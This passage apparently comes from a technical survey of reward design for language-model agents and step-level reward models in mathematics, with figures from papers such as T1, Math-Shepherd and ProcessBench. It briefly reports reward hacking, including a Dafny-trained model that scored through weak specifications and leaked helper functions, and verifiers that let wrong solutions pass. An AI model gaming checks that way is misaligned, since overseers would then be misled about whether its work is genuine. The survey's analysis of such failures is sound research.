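Cutting episodes at random points adds almost nothing to GRPO, so the benefit comes from cutting at events that matter. A detector that misses half of these events still adds ten points on ALFWorld, so a hand-written detector may be useful even if it is incomplete.

In the last row, the agent trained without the whole-trajectory term does far worse than GRPO on ALFWorld but better than GRPO on WebShop. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an ALFWorld agent can learn actions that reach milestones and still lead to failure, whereas in WebShop, reaching the milestones mostly means the purchase is going well. The formula supports this explanation. The segment term compares only attempts that reached a given milestone, and actions after the last milestone have no segment advantage. An agent that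 heats the mug efficiently and then wanders until time runs out therefore gets no penalty from this term for the wandering. Only the whole-trajectory term distinguishes that attempt from a success. Because the segment reward is not potential-based, the whole-trajectory term is also the method's main protection against changing which policy is best.

The row for γ = 1 gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these figures. With γ = 1, every action in a completed segment earns R, so the baseline is also R and all segment advantages are zero. This version should then be the same as GRPO, according to the published formula. The two are one point apart on ALFWorld but 7.3 points apart on WebShop. Either the code differs from the formula or a gap of that size can arise by chance, which is plausible because all runs used a single random seed and each evaluation covered only 128 samples. Differences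 of a few points in these tables therefore mean little, but the drop to 23.4% is much too large to be noise.

### One payment for every test passed

T1, which Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, uses checkpoints more simply. It is a model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token, and it learned from 15,000 terminal tasks. Each task has a verifier made up of separate tests, called assertions. When the agent stops, the training program counts the assertions that pass, P, and pays

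r = P / 20

once, on the last token. This is partial credit, so it gives up policy invariance, and it has no bonus for finishing. The median task has four assertions, and on such a task an agent earns 0.15 for passing three and 0.20 for passing all of them.

Yang and colleagues divide the number of passed assertions by 20 for every task, rather than by the task's own total. Dividing by the total would give 0.5 both for passing 10 of 20 tests on a hard task and for passing 2 of 4 on an easy one, although the first usually takes much more work. Dividing by 20 gives 0.5 and 0.1. This assumes that each assertion represents a similar amount of work, which the team aimed for but could not guarantee. Within a single task, the two rewards differ only by a constant factor, so they rank attempts identically. Across tasks, the fixed divisor gives those with more tests more influence on the model's weights.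 The divisor is close to the 90th percentile of assertions per task, and it stays the same for the whole run because changing it would shift the values the critic is learning to predict.

If the list of individual results is missing, the program gives a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. This prevents a solved task from scoring zero, but solving a four-assertion task then earns 1 instead of the 0.2 it would earn with the list.

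T1 makes only one attempt at each task in a batch, so there is no group average to serve as a baseline, and a critic has to do the job. The training uses no discount, and the advantage of an action reduces to

A_t = r − V(s_t),

the final reward minus what the critic predicted just before the action. Suppose the critic predicts 0.35 at the start, the agent then deletes a folder it needed, the prediction falls to 0.15, and the attempt ends with 0.15. Every action up to and including the deletion gets about −0.20, and the later ones get about 0. The critic thus spares the agent's later actions from blame, though not the harmless ones that came before the mistake. A graded reward also gives the critic something to learn before the agent's first success, because the number of assertions passed varies from task to task.

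The critic needs training of its own. Yang and colleagues measured its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for anything worse. In an earlier run, an untrained critic started at −33.6 and was still negative in about half of the recorded steps. For T1, they trained the critic in advance on another set of tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. But a good critic was not enough by itself, since in earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's predictions improved while the agent's reward stayed flat.

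The main evaluation was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks outside the training data. Imitating successful attempts had already raised the base model's score from 43.8% to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 56.2% after 10 steps. The score then stayed between 55% and 57% for the next 50 steps and reached 64.0% at step 110. The team tested a checkpoint every ten steps and reported the best, which slightly inflates the final figure, but the gain of 13 tasks is well beyond the difference of about three tasks between repeated tests. Almost all of the gain came on tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%. Success on hard tasks rose only from 30% to 33%, which is a little disappointing for a reward intended to help with tasks the agent can't yet finish.

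### How much of T1's gain comes from the reward?

Yang and colleagues also trained with a binary reward, and that run reached only 47.2%. They warn against treating this as a clean comparison, because the runs also differed in their tasks, their starting model and a technique for stabilising training. No experiment changed the reward alone, and the binary run had the further disadvantages of starting from the base model, at 43.8%, and with an untrained critic.

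There is also good evidence that binary rewards can work on terminal tasks. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with an outcome-only reward and a variant of GRPO with 32 attempts per task, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. Training on Li and colleagues' tasks with the same recipe raised it to 27.3%. Ivison and colleagues deliberately varied the difficulty of their tasks, and all 32 attempts failed in only about 40% of the groups. An agent needs partial credit less when much of its training data gives it a usable comparison. T1's reward probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

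The team's test of GRPO is also hard to interpret. With the same tasks and reward as T1, GRPO scored 51.7% (46 of 89 tasks) at both step 10 and step 20. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to groups with equal rewards, the shared advantage for every token, and repeated attempts at each task that could have gone to new ones. These are real drawbacks, but two checkpoints are a short trial, whereas Ivison and colleagues ran their GRPO variant for 500 steps. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, which cancels any constant factor in a task's reward, so changing from the ratio to the count made no difference in this run.

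Rewarding each passed test can also encourage an agent to keep going so that it passes more. Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably in some of their 27-billion-parameter runs, and it passed 50 in one run with a length penalty. In Li and colleagues' run with a model of the same size, attempts grew from about 20 turns to over 30 as the average reward rose from 0.11 to 0.14. T1's attempts grew from 10 turns to about 21 during training and then levelled off, so the team did not add a length penalty. On the benchmark, though, T1 averaged 94 turns, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning.

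An agent can take more turns because it is doing more useful work, or for a reason unrelated to the reward. In another run, a faulty setting made 98% of the agent's attempts to summarise its own history fail. The agent lost the record of what it had done and repeated it, which raised the average number of turns from 22 to 30.

### Using a solver to check every action

In some environments, a program can check each action rather than only subgoals. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (May 2026), Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three puzzles that ordinary software can already solve or play well. At each state, a solver works out the best actions. The model earns +1 for choosing one of them, 0 for another legal action, and −1 for an illegal or unreadable one.

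| Puzzle | What the solver computes | Actions that earn +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | The shortest solutions from the current position | The first move of any shortest solution |
| Sudoku | The completed grid and the digits still possible in each cell | The correct digit in a cell with the fewest possibilities |
| Minesweeper | The probability of a mine in each hidden square | A certain reveal or flag, or the least risky guess if nothing is certain |

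In Sudoku, a wrong digit also earns −1. The Minesweeper solver uses only the visible board, so it doesn't reward the model for lucky guesses.

At every state, the model proposes four actions. The training program gives each action a reward, subtracts the average of the four rewards, and rescales the differences across the batch. For example, if the rewards are +1, 0, 0 and 0, the differences are +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. The program skips states where all four rewards are equal. It then plays one of the actions with the highest reward and repeats the procedure from the new state.

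The choice of action matters a great deal in long tasks. In the ten-stage task from the first section, suppose each stage takes one action. If the model proposes four actions per stage and a checker picks one that passes, if there is one, the chance of getting through a stage rises from 50% to 94%. The chance of passing all ten stages rises from about 0.1% to 52%. The agent can then practise the late stages long before it could reach them without the checker.

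Success rates were as follows, in percent, with the solver helping only during training:

| Puzzle | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | Verifiable process rewards | Solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

VinePPO estimates the value of a state by having the model finish the game from there several times. This doesn't need a solver, but the estimates contain little information when the model almost never wins.

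Yuan and colleagues did not match the amount of computation across methods. Their method and GRPO each generated 256 responses for the first move of an update, but the number generated for later moves depended on how the games went. The method that used a solver also received far more information, because knowing the right move is much more informative than knowing only whether the game was won or lost. Yuan and colleagues did not test the natural alternative of training the model to copy the solver's moves. The results show that reliable feedback on each move is valuable, but not that reinforcement learning is the best way to use it.

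The feedback has to be reliable. Swapping the +1 and 0 labels on a random 20% of legal moves in Sokoban cut success from 28.4% to 14.6%, not much above GRPO. Swapping 40% cut it to 16.8%. The higher score at 40% than at 20% is probably noise, but both are about half of the original figure.

Yuan and colleagues rightly make no general claim of policy invariance, because adding up their rewards can favor a detour in Sokoban. Suppose the agent is ten moves from the solution. Going straight there earns ten rewards of +1. Stepping away first earns 0, but the eleven moves that remain then earn +1 each, so the detour has a higher total. The method avoids this problem by judging each action only on its immediate reward. The agent then does best by choosing a +1 action every time, which means playing like the solver. That is ideal in Sokoban, but in Minesweeper it makes the solver's 78.6% the natural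 target.

A program can already solve Sokoban every time, so a model that succeeds 28% of the time is of little use unless its training carries over to other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding the three games to training on mathematics, and found modest transfer. The average score across seven reasoning benchmarks was 49.3% with mathematics alone, 51.3% with games under GRPO, and 52.8% with games under verifiable process rewards. On ALFWorld, which none of the models had trained on, the figures were 11.6%, 11.0% and 16.1%. For customer-service tasks, which have no exact solver, the team replaced the program with another language model that suggested good actions. Success on held-out airline tasks rose to 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO.

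### What the checks cost

Running a check usually takes less time and effort than writing the tasks, making sure the verifiers measure the right thing, or running the environments. Yuan and colleagues' Sokoban solver takes about 0.1 seconds per step, and the other two take less than a thousandth of a second.

A terminal task written by people can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Li and colleagues reduced this to about 5 cents by having a language model extend existing tasks. The model first lengthens a working solution, then updates the verifier and the instructions to match. A program runs the new solution on a fresh machine, and the task is kept only if the solution passes and the instructions or files reveal everything the verifier requires. One task began as a request to compare two pairs of files in three formats, with a ten-line solution. After 15 rounds of extension, the agent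 also had to repair faulty settings and data, write reports and pass a set of tests, and the solution was 347 lines long.

In a small trial, 74% of the candidate tasks passed validation when the model wrote the solution first, against 55% when it wrote the instructions first. From 639 starting tasks, the process produced 37,484 new ones for roughly $1,900. The new tasks became steadily harder. A much stronger model solved 90% of a sample from the first round within four tries, but only 2.5% of a sample from the last round, where it still passed 17% of the checks on average. Partial credit can help most on tasks like these.

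A working solution proves that a task is possible, but not that the verifier rejects bad solutions. Two projects used a language model to decide which of the programs that check the agent's progress to trust. In Ivison and colleagues' audit, the model rated 76.4% of the verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution. In 10.9% of the tasks, the starting files revealed the answer. The team repaired the tasks it could and dropped the rest. T1's binary run used a larger version of this dataset, possibly from before the repairs, which might be another reason for its weak result. Yang and colleagues audited 15,000 of their generated tasks, and the model accepted only 5,902 at first. They then repaired 6,875 and checked again.

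Even a verifier that uses mathematical proofs is only useful for training if it checks the right properties. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its written specification. The model reached a reward of 53.9% on held-out tasks, but the researchers then found that it could score easily through weak specifications, leaked helper functions and rewards for intermediate build stages. After they filtered the tasks, a new run ended at 9.7%. The remaining tasks were also harder, so false success may not account for the whole drop, but much of the original progress was clearly not genuine.

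The environments are expensive because each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer that the agent can change freely. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes for one training run of their 9-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,150 from a commercial provider. For T1, a batch took hundreds of sandbox-hours and each training step lasted almost an hour, so 110 steps took more than four days. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts at each step, Yang and colleagues started 560 attempts, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest tasks and received no reward for any tests they had passed.

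## What does it take to label the steps of a mathematical solution?

A program can label a Sokoban move in a tenth of a second because the rules determine what every position means. A PRM for mathematics also learns from labelled steps, but no program can label most of them this way. Researchers first paid people to label them and later used language models for most of the work, which changed both the meaning and the cost of the labels.

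### Why a line of argument is hard to check

A program can inspect the disk to check what an agent's command did, but a step in a mathematical solution changes nothing outside the text. To label a step such as "by symmetry, we can assume that a is larger than b", a verifier has to determine whether the problem really is symmetric, which may take as much mathematics as solving it.

It is also unclear where a step begins and ends. A step is usually defined as the text between two blank lines. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph, so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods that merge neighbouring steps or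 divide the text according to the model's confidence. The choice matters because a paragraph treated as one step gets a single bad label even if it contains two sound deductions and only one mistake.

A step can be correct but useless. For example, 2x + 2 = 10 implies 2x + 3 = 11, and a model could keep adding 1 to both sides forever without writing anything false.

Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to label. In the five-line solution from the first section, line 4 turned 2x + 2 = 10 into 2x = 12, and line 5 correctly concluded that x = 6. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids judging line 5 by itself by labeling prefixes, meaning everything up to a given point. The first three prefixes are free of errors and the last two are not. If the model adds a sixth line, "Check: 2(6 + 3) − 4 = 14, not 10, so 2x = 8 and x = 4," that line repairs the solution, but the prefix that ends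 with it still contains an error.

Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness labels, which record whether the reasoning is sound, from value labels, which record how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point. After line 4 the reasoning is wrong, but the value might still be 0.4 if the model often checks its work. Rewarding changes in value is potential-based shaping, so adding 1 to both sides gets no reward, whereas rewarding every correct line encourages the model to pad its solution.

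### Paying people to find the first mistake

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected human labels for solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each annotator saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution by a 70-billion-parameter model, and marked the model's first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The team labelled every step before the mark as correct and the rest as incorrect.

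Few applicants qualified to label even grade-school problems. Applicants had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 joined the project. The team later discarded the work of four of them, who agreed too rarely with their colleagues, and ended up with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Annotators agreed on the first mistake in 92% of the training solutions that two of them had labelled. This figure is slightly high because the team had already removed the people who disagreed most. Annotators had more trouble with solutions that reached the right answer, such as one that says a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly gives 12 masks for two days. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning in solutions with right answers was free of errors, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement because most of the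 solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 for finding the first mistake and 0.34 for judging solutions with right answers.

The labels also added little. Uesato and colleagues compared their PRM with an outcome reward model (ORM), which trains only on whether final answers are right. They used each model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Among the right answers, 3.5% had faulty reasoning with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. The PRM had started as a copy of the ORM, so the comparison measures only what the human labels added.

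The ORM had learned to judge steps from final answers. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is less likely to produce a wrong result.

### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions, and a model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. They rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct and easy to verify, and a positive one also makes progress.

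In the first phase, labellers rated several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made almost no progress. In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the data, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped rating steps at the first negative one.

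The team collected 1,085,590 labels and trained on about 800,000 of them, which covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The rest were for quality control or came from tasks that labellers could not complete. To join the second phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The team also mixed more test questions into the work.

Because labels were expensive, the team mostly showed people solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so the labels were sure to correct it. In a smaller simulation, where the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

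The resulting PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions to each. An ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent examinations, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The ORM and the PRM had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of small models trained on identical solutions, which the large PRM again labelled. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. The trend suggests that a few step labels train a model about as well as many outcome labels, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference.

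Labeling each solution only up to its first mistake skews the dataset toward correct steps. Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, but 73% of the steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that PRMs trained on such data give too much credit to wrong steps, especially fluent ones.

### Having a model finish the solution

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the human labellers. Their method needs only problems with known final answers:

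1. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program splits them into steps.
2. For each step, another model, called the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to that step. It finishes the solution N times.
3. A program compares the N final answers with the known answer.
4. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.
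5. A PRM learns to predict the label from the text up to that step.

These labels, called Monte Carlo step labels, require no human judge. Whether a step counts as progress depends instead on an answer key and the completer's skill.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with N set to 8, and trained on the hard labels because they were simpler to use. Given 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, the PRM chose a correct one for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. The team attributes this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's human labels covering GPT-4's solutions rather than those of the models the team was using.

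The method was checked against 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made them less accurate, because a hard label marks a step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, and each extra continuation gives a wrong step another chance to be marked correct.

### How far eight continuations can be trusted

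Suppose the completer reaches the right answer in 30% of continuations from a given step. The soft label should be 0.30, but eight continuations produce this range of labels:

| Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 29.6% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 25.4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.625 or more | 5.8% |

With eight continuations and a true rate of 30%, a label's standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 8), or about 0.16. About one label in four is 0.125 or lower, and about one in five is 0.5 or higher. Comparisons between steps are even less reliable. If two neighbouring steps both have a true rate of 30%, their labels differ by at least 0.25 in 41% of cases, so a step that changed nothing can appear to have greatly helped or hurt the solution. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many continuations.

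A wrong step can also score well without any bad luck in the sampling. The completer may conclude from the false line 4, 2x = 12, that x = 6, substitute it into the original equation, get 14 instead of 10 and correct the mistake. If three of the eight continuations do this, line 4 gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. The soft label is a reasonable estimate of value, but both labels are misleading about whether line 4 is correct.

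This explains the effect of larger N. If 10% of continuations from a wrong step still reach the right answer, the step's hard label is 1 in 34% of cases with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. But a correct step in a difficult problem may lead to the right answer only 10% of the time, and with eight continuations it gets a hard label of 0 in 43% of cases. Extra continuations make the second error rarer but the first more common. No choice of N can separate these two steps, because both lead to the right answer equally often.

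The method also uses a lot of computation. Eight continuations per step for 10,000 ten-step solutions makes 800,000 continuations. If all steps are equally long and the completer's solutions also have ten steps, the completer writes 36 times as much text as the original solutions contain. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which uses less computation because it looks for the first error by binary search. It tests a step in the middle, then searches the half that must contain the error. This takes at most four tests for ten steps, or 320,000 continuations, but it can miss the error if the completer recovers from mistakes. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. The weak one is less likely to reach the right answer after a wrong step, and the strong one is less likely to fail after a correct step.

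### ProcessBench

The *Math-Shepherd* team tested its PRM by having it pick solutions, where only the final answer counts. Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, built ProcessBench to test whether a model can find mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If it is right on a share a of the faulty solutions and a share c of the correct ones, its score is

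F1 = 2ac / (a + c),

the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. For example, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the mistake in only 4% of the faulty ones. Its F1 there is 7.7 out of 100, although the ordinary average of the two shares is almost 50.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated so often that the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators had to agree on each label. If the first three did not, the team added up to two more, and it discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard ones, so real mistakes could be harder to find than those in the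 benchmark.

They also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labeling uses a right answer as evidence that the earlier steps were sound, and this evidence is weakest for the problems where a PRM would be most useful.

### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different kinds of labels. For the judge labels, a 72-billion-parameter language model read each solution and assessed every step. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

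| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. Human labels did best at finding mistakes, with less than a third as much data, and they carried over to harder problems even though the labellers had seen only MATH questions. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels had an F1 of 44.3, compared with 36.1 for the judge and 19.8 for the team's Monte Carlo labels. But on GSM8K, where solutions with right answers seldom contain a wrong step, Monte Carlo labels scored highest at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge.

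In the last column, the team's Monte Carlo labels do best, and the human labels do worse than the judge's. The differences are small, and all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The test also penalizes a PRM for rejecting a flawed solution that has the right answer, so a PRM can score better by missing errors. Researchers who tuned their PRMs only on such tests could easily have concluded that Monte Carlo labels were as good as human ones.

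Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% remained, and a PRM trained on them found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Requiring several successful continuations for a step to be labeled correct made the PRM worse.

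The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released used this filter and reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on PRM800K. By January 2025, machine labels were giving better results than the main human dataset, with the help of more data and a much larger model as judge. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3, but o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 without special training when the researchers asked it to find the first mistake. A PRM of this kind is useful mainly because it saves compute by scoring every step in a single pass over the solution instead of writing out an analysis.

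### Labels without an answer key

Monte Carlo labels still need problems with known answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) showed that a verifier model can label steps without known answers if it checks each solution many times. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter verifier then checked every solution 16 times, about a million checks in total, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the team picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM to write checks like these.

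This PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the verifier checked each solution once. When the verifier was given the right answer but checked only once, the score was 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer biases the verifier, which then approves flawed steps that precede a right answer and rejects sound steps that precede a wrong one. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that providing the answer does harm, but it suggests that repeated checking can replace it.

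The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the machine labels. They agreed with the majority vote on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%. If each check were right 76% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the remaining errors are therefore probably ones that the verifier makes again and again, and further votes would not remove them. The PRM also scored below the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' smaller model, whose labels depended on answer keys. (The team went on to train a policy with its PRM, a use that the section after next takes up.)

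### Is human annotation still the main cost?

Several recent methods try to avoid even the continuations and the judges. *FreePRM* (2025) trains a PRM without true step labels. *SPRM* (2026) estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome from only whether the final answers were right, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also learns from outcomes. The labels that take the least work to produce can still be poor at locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are guesses that stand in for real labels. The strongest model overall in its comparison was Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which was more than a year and a half old by then and was trained on step labels at a large scale.

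People now mostly audit samples of the labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (October 2026) used Monte Carlo labels for reasoning about software tests. The researchers reviewed 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information, a 32-billion-parameter model labelled the steps, and human reviewers agreed with it on 84% of the steps in 50 trajectories. A second audit compared the labels with those of a frontier model. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. The last figure is rough because only a tenth of the audited steps were intermediate reasoning, but it fits the low agreement that Uesato and colleagues found among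 people.

Computation has thus largely replaced human annotation as the main expense in training a PRM for mathematics, though some methods also require the work of writing answer keys. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge, and notes that automatic labels can be worse than human ones.

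People are harder to replace in testing. Some benchmarks reduce their work. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that for PRMBench, a language model inserts the errors and people only verify them. But every F1 score above depends on experts who read 3,400 solutions and agreed about them. Even experts would probably agree less often on problems much harder than those in Omni-MATH, and paying for more of their time would not fully solve that.

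## Can mathematical problems be given subgoals that a program can check?

Step labels are expensive because people or models have to judge arguments written in ordinary language. For some mathematical problems, a program can check an intermediate result instead, if the result is a number with a known value or a statement in a formal language with exact rules. Researchers have trained models with rewards based on both kinds of check, with modest gains so far.

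### Turning a geometry proof into numbers

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Milestones over Outcome*, introduced Sub-Goal Verifiable Reward for geometry problems with diagrams. Nobody has to write the subgoals by hand. Software called TrustGeoGen generates each problem together with a formal proof, and checks that every statement in the proof follows from the earlier ones. Fixed rules then turn each statement into a question with a numerical answer:

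| Statement in the proof | Value the model must give | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD are equally long | Length of AB divided by length of CD | 1 |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | Angle between them | 90 |
| AB is parallel to CD | Angle between them | 0 |
| A, B, C and D lie on one circle | Sum of two opposite angles | 180 |

The last value in the list answers the original problem. The prompt names all n quantities, and the reward is the share that the model gets right:

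R = (number of correct values) / n.

This gives partial credit, and the final answer counts no more than any other value. If there are eight values, a model that gets only the final answer wrong earns 0.875.

Existing models often reached the right answer despite a mistake along the way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, gave the right final answer to 82.8% of the test problems but got every value right in only 44.5%, so in 38% of the problems it reached the right answer with at least one wrong intermediate value. Part of this gap arises because each additional value is another chance for an error. The model got 88.7% of all values right, and at that rate, eight independent values would all be right only 38% of the time.

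Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 problems. The share of correct values on new problems from the same source rose from 50.2% to 87.7%, but the share of problems with every value correct rose only from 2.3% to 15.2%. Many of the correct values are 0, 1, 90 or 180, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct deduction, so the model may have learned to guess these common constants while still missing the harder values.

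Tests from other sources are more informative. The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Final-answer reward | Subgoal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other geometry sets, average | 45.5 | 43.4 | 49.6 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 26.5 | 31.3 | 38.6 |
| MATH-500 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| LiveBench-Reasoning | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| VisuLogic (visual puzzles) | 26.4 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

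The gain of about four points on other geometry sets is a better guide than the headline figure of 9.7, which includes the subgoal scores. Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects, although final-answer training also helped on AMC and MATH-500. The middle column may be unreliable, because several of its figures are identical to those for a 3-billion-parameter model, which looks like a copying error. A stricter reward, given only when every value was right, sometimes worked better than partial credit, with scores of 65.6% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on LiveBench-Reasoning.

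### Checking every step of a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. The user states a theorem, which becomes the goal, and then enters commands called tactics. Each tactic proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and Lean reports an error if the tactic fails. In the five-line solution from the first section, Lean would accept the step from 2x + 6 − 4 = 10 to 2x + 2 = 10 and reject the next one, to 2x = 12, without anyone having to label either step. But Lean would also accept a useless step, such as adding 1 to both sides, because it checks only whether a step is valid.

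*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these checks as rewards. Every tactic in a complete proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The training program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

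Even if every attempt in a group fails, this method discourages faulty tactics twice as strongly as sound ones. If one attempt in four succeeds, the step scores matter much less. Each tactic in a failed proof then gets −0.58 from GRPO and a step score of −0.30 if it is sound or −0.35 if it is faulty.

The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, a test of 244 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model proved 56.7% before training, 57.9% after training on outcomes alone and 59.2% with step scores added. The step scores' gain was about three problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, neither reward helped with 64 attempts. Knowing which steps were sound also added little. When Kim and Yun discarded Lean's information about individual steps by giving every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, the MiniF2F score fell from 59.2% to 58.7% with 64 attempts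 but rose from 57.1% to 57.7% with 32, and ProofNet scores fell by about a point.

Kim and Yun interpret their scores as approximating potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. The resemblance is loose, since a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.05 regardless of how much it advanced the proof.

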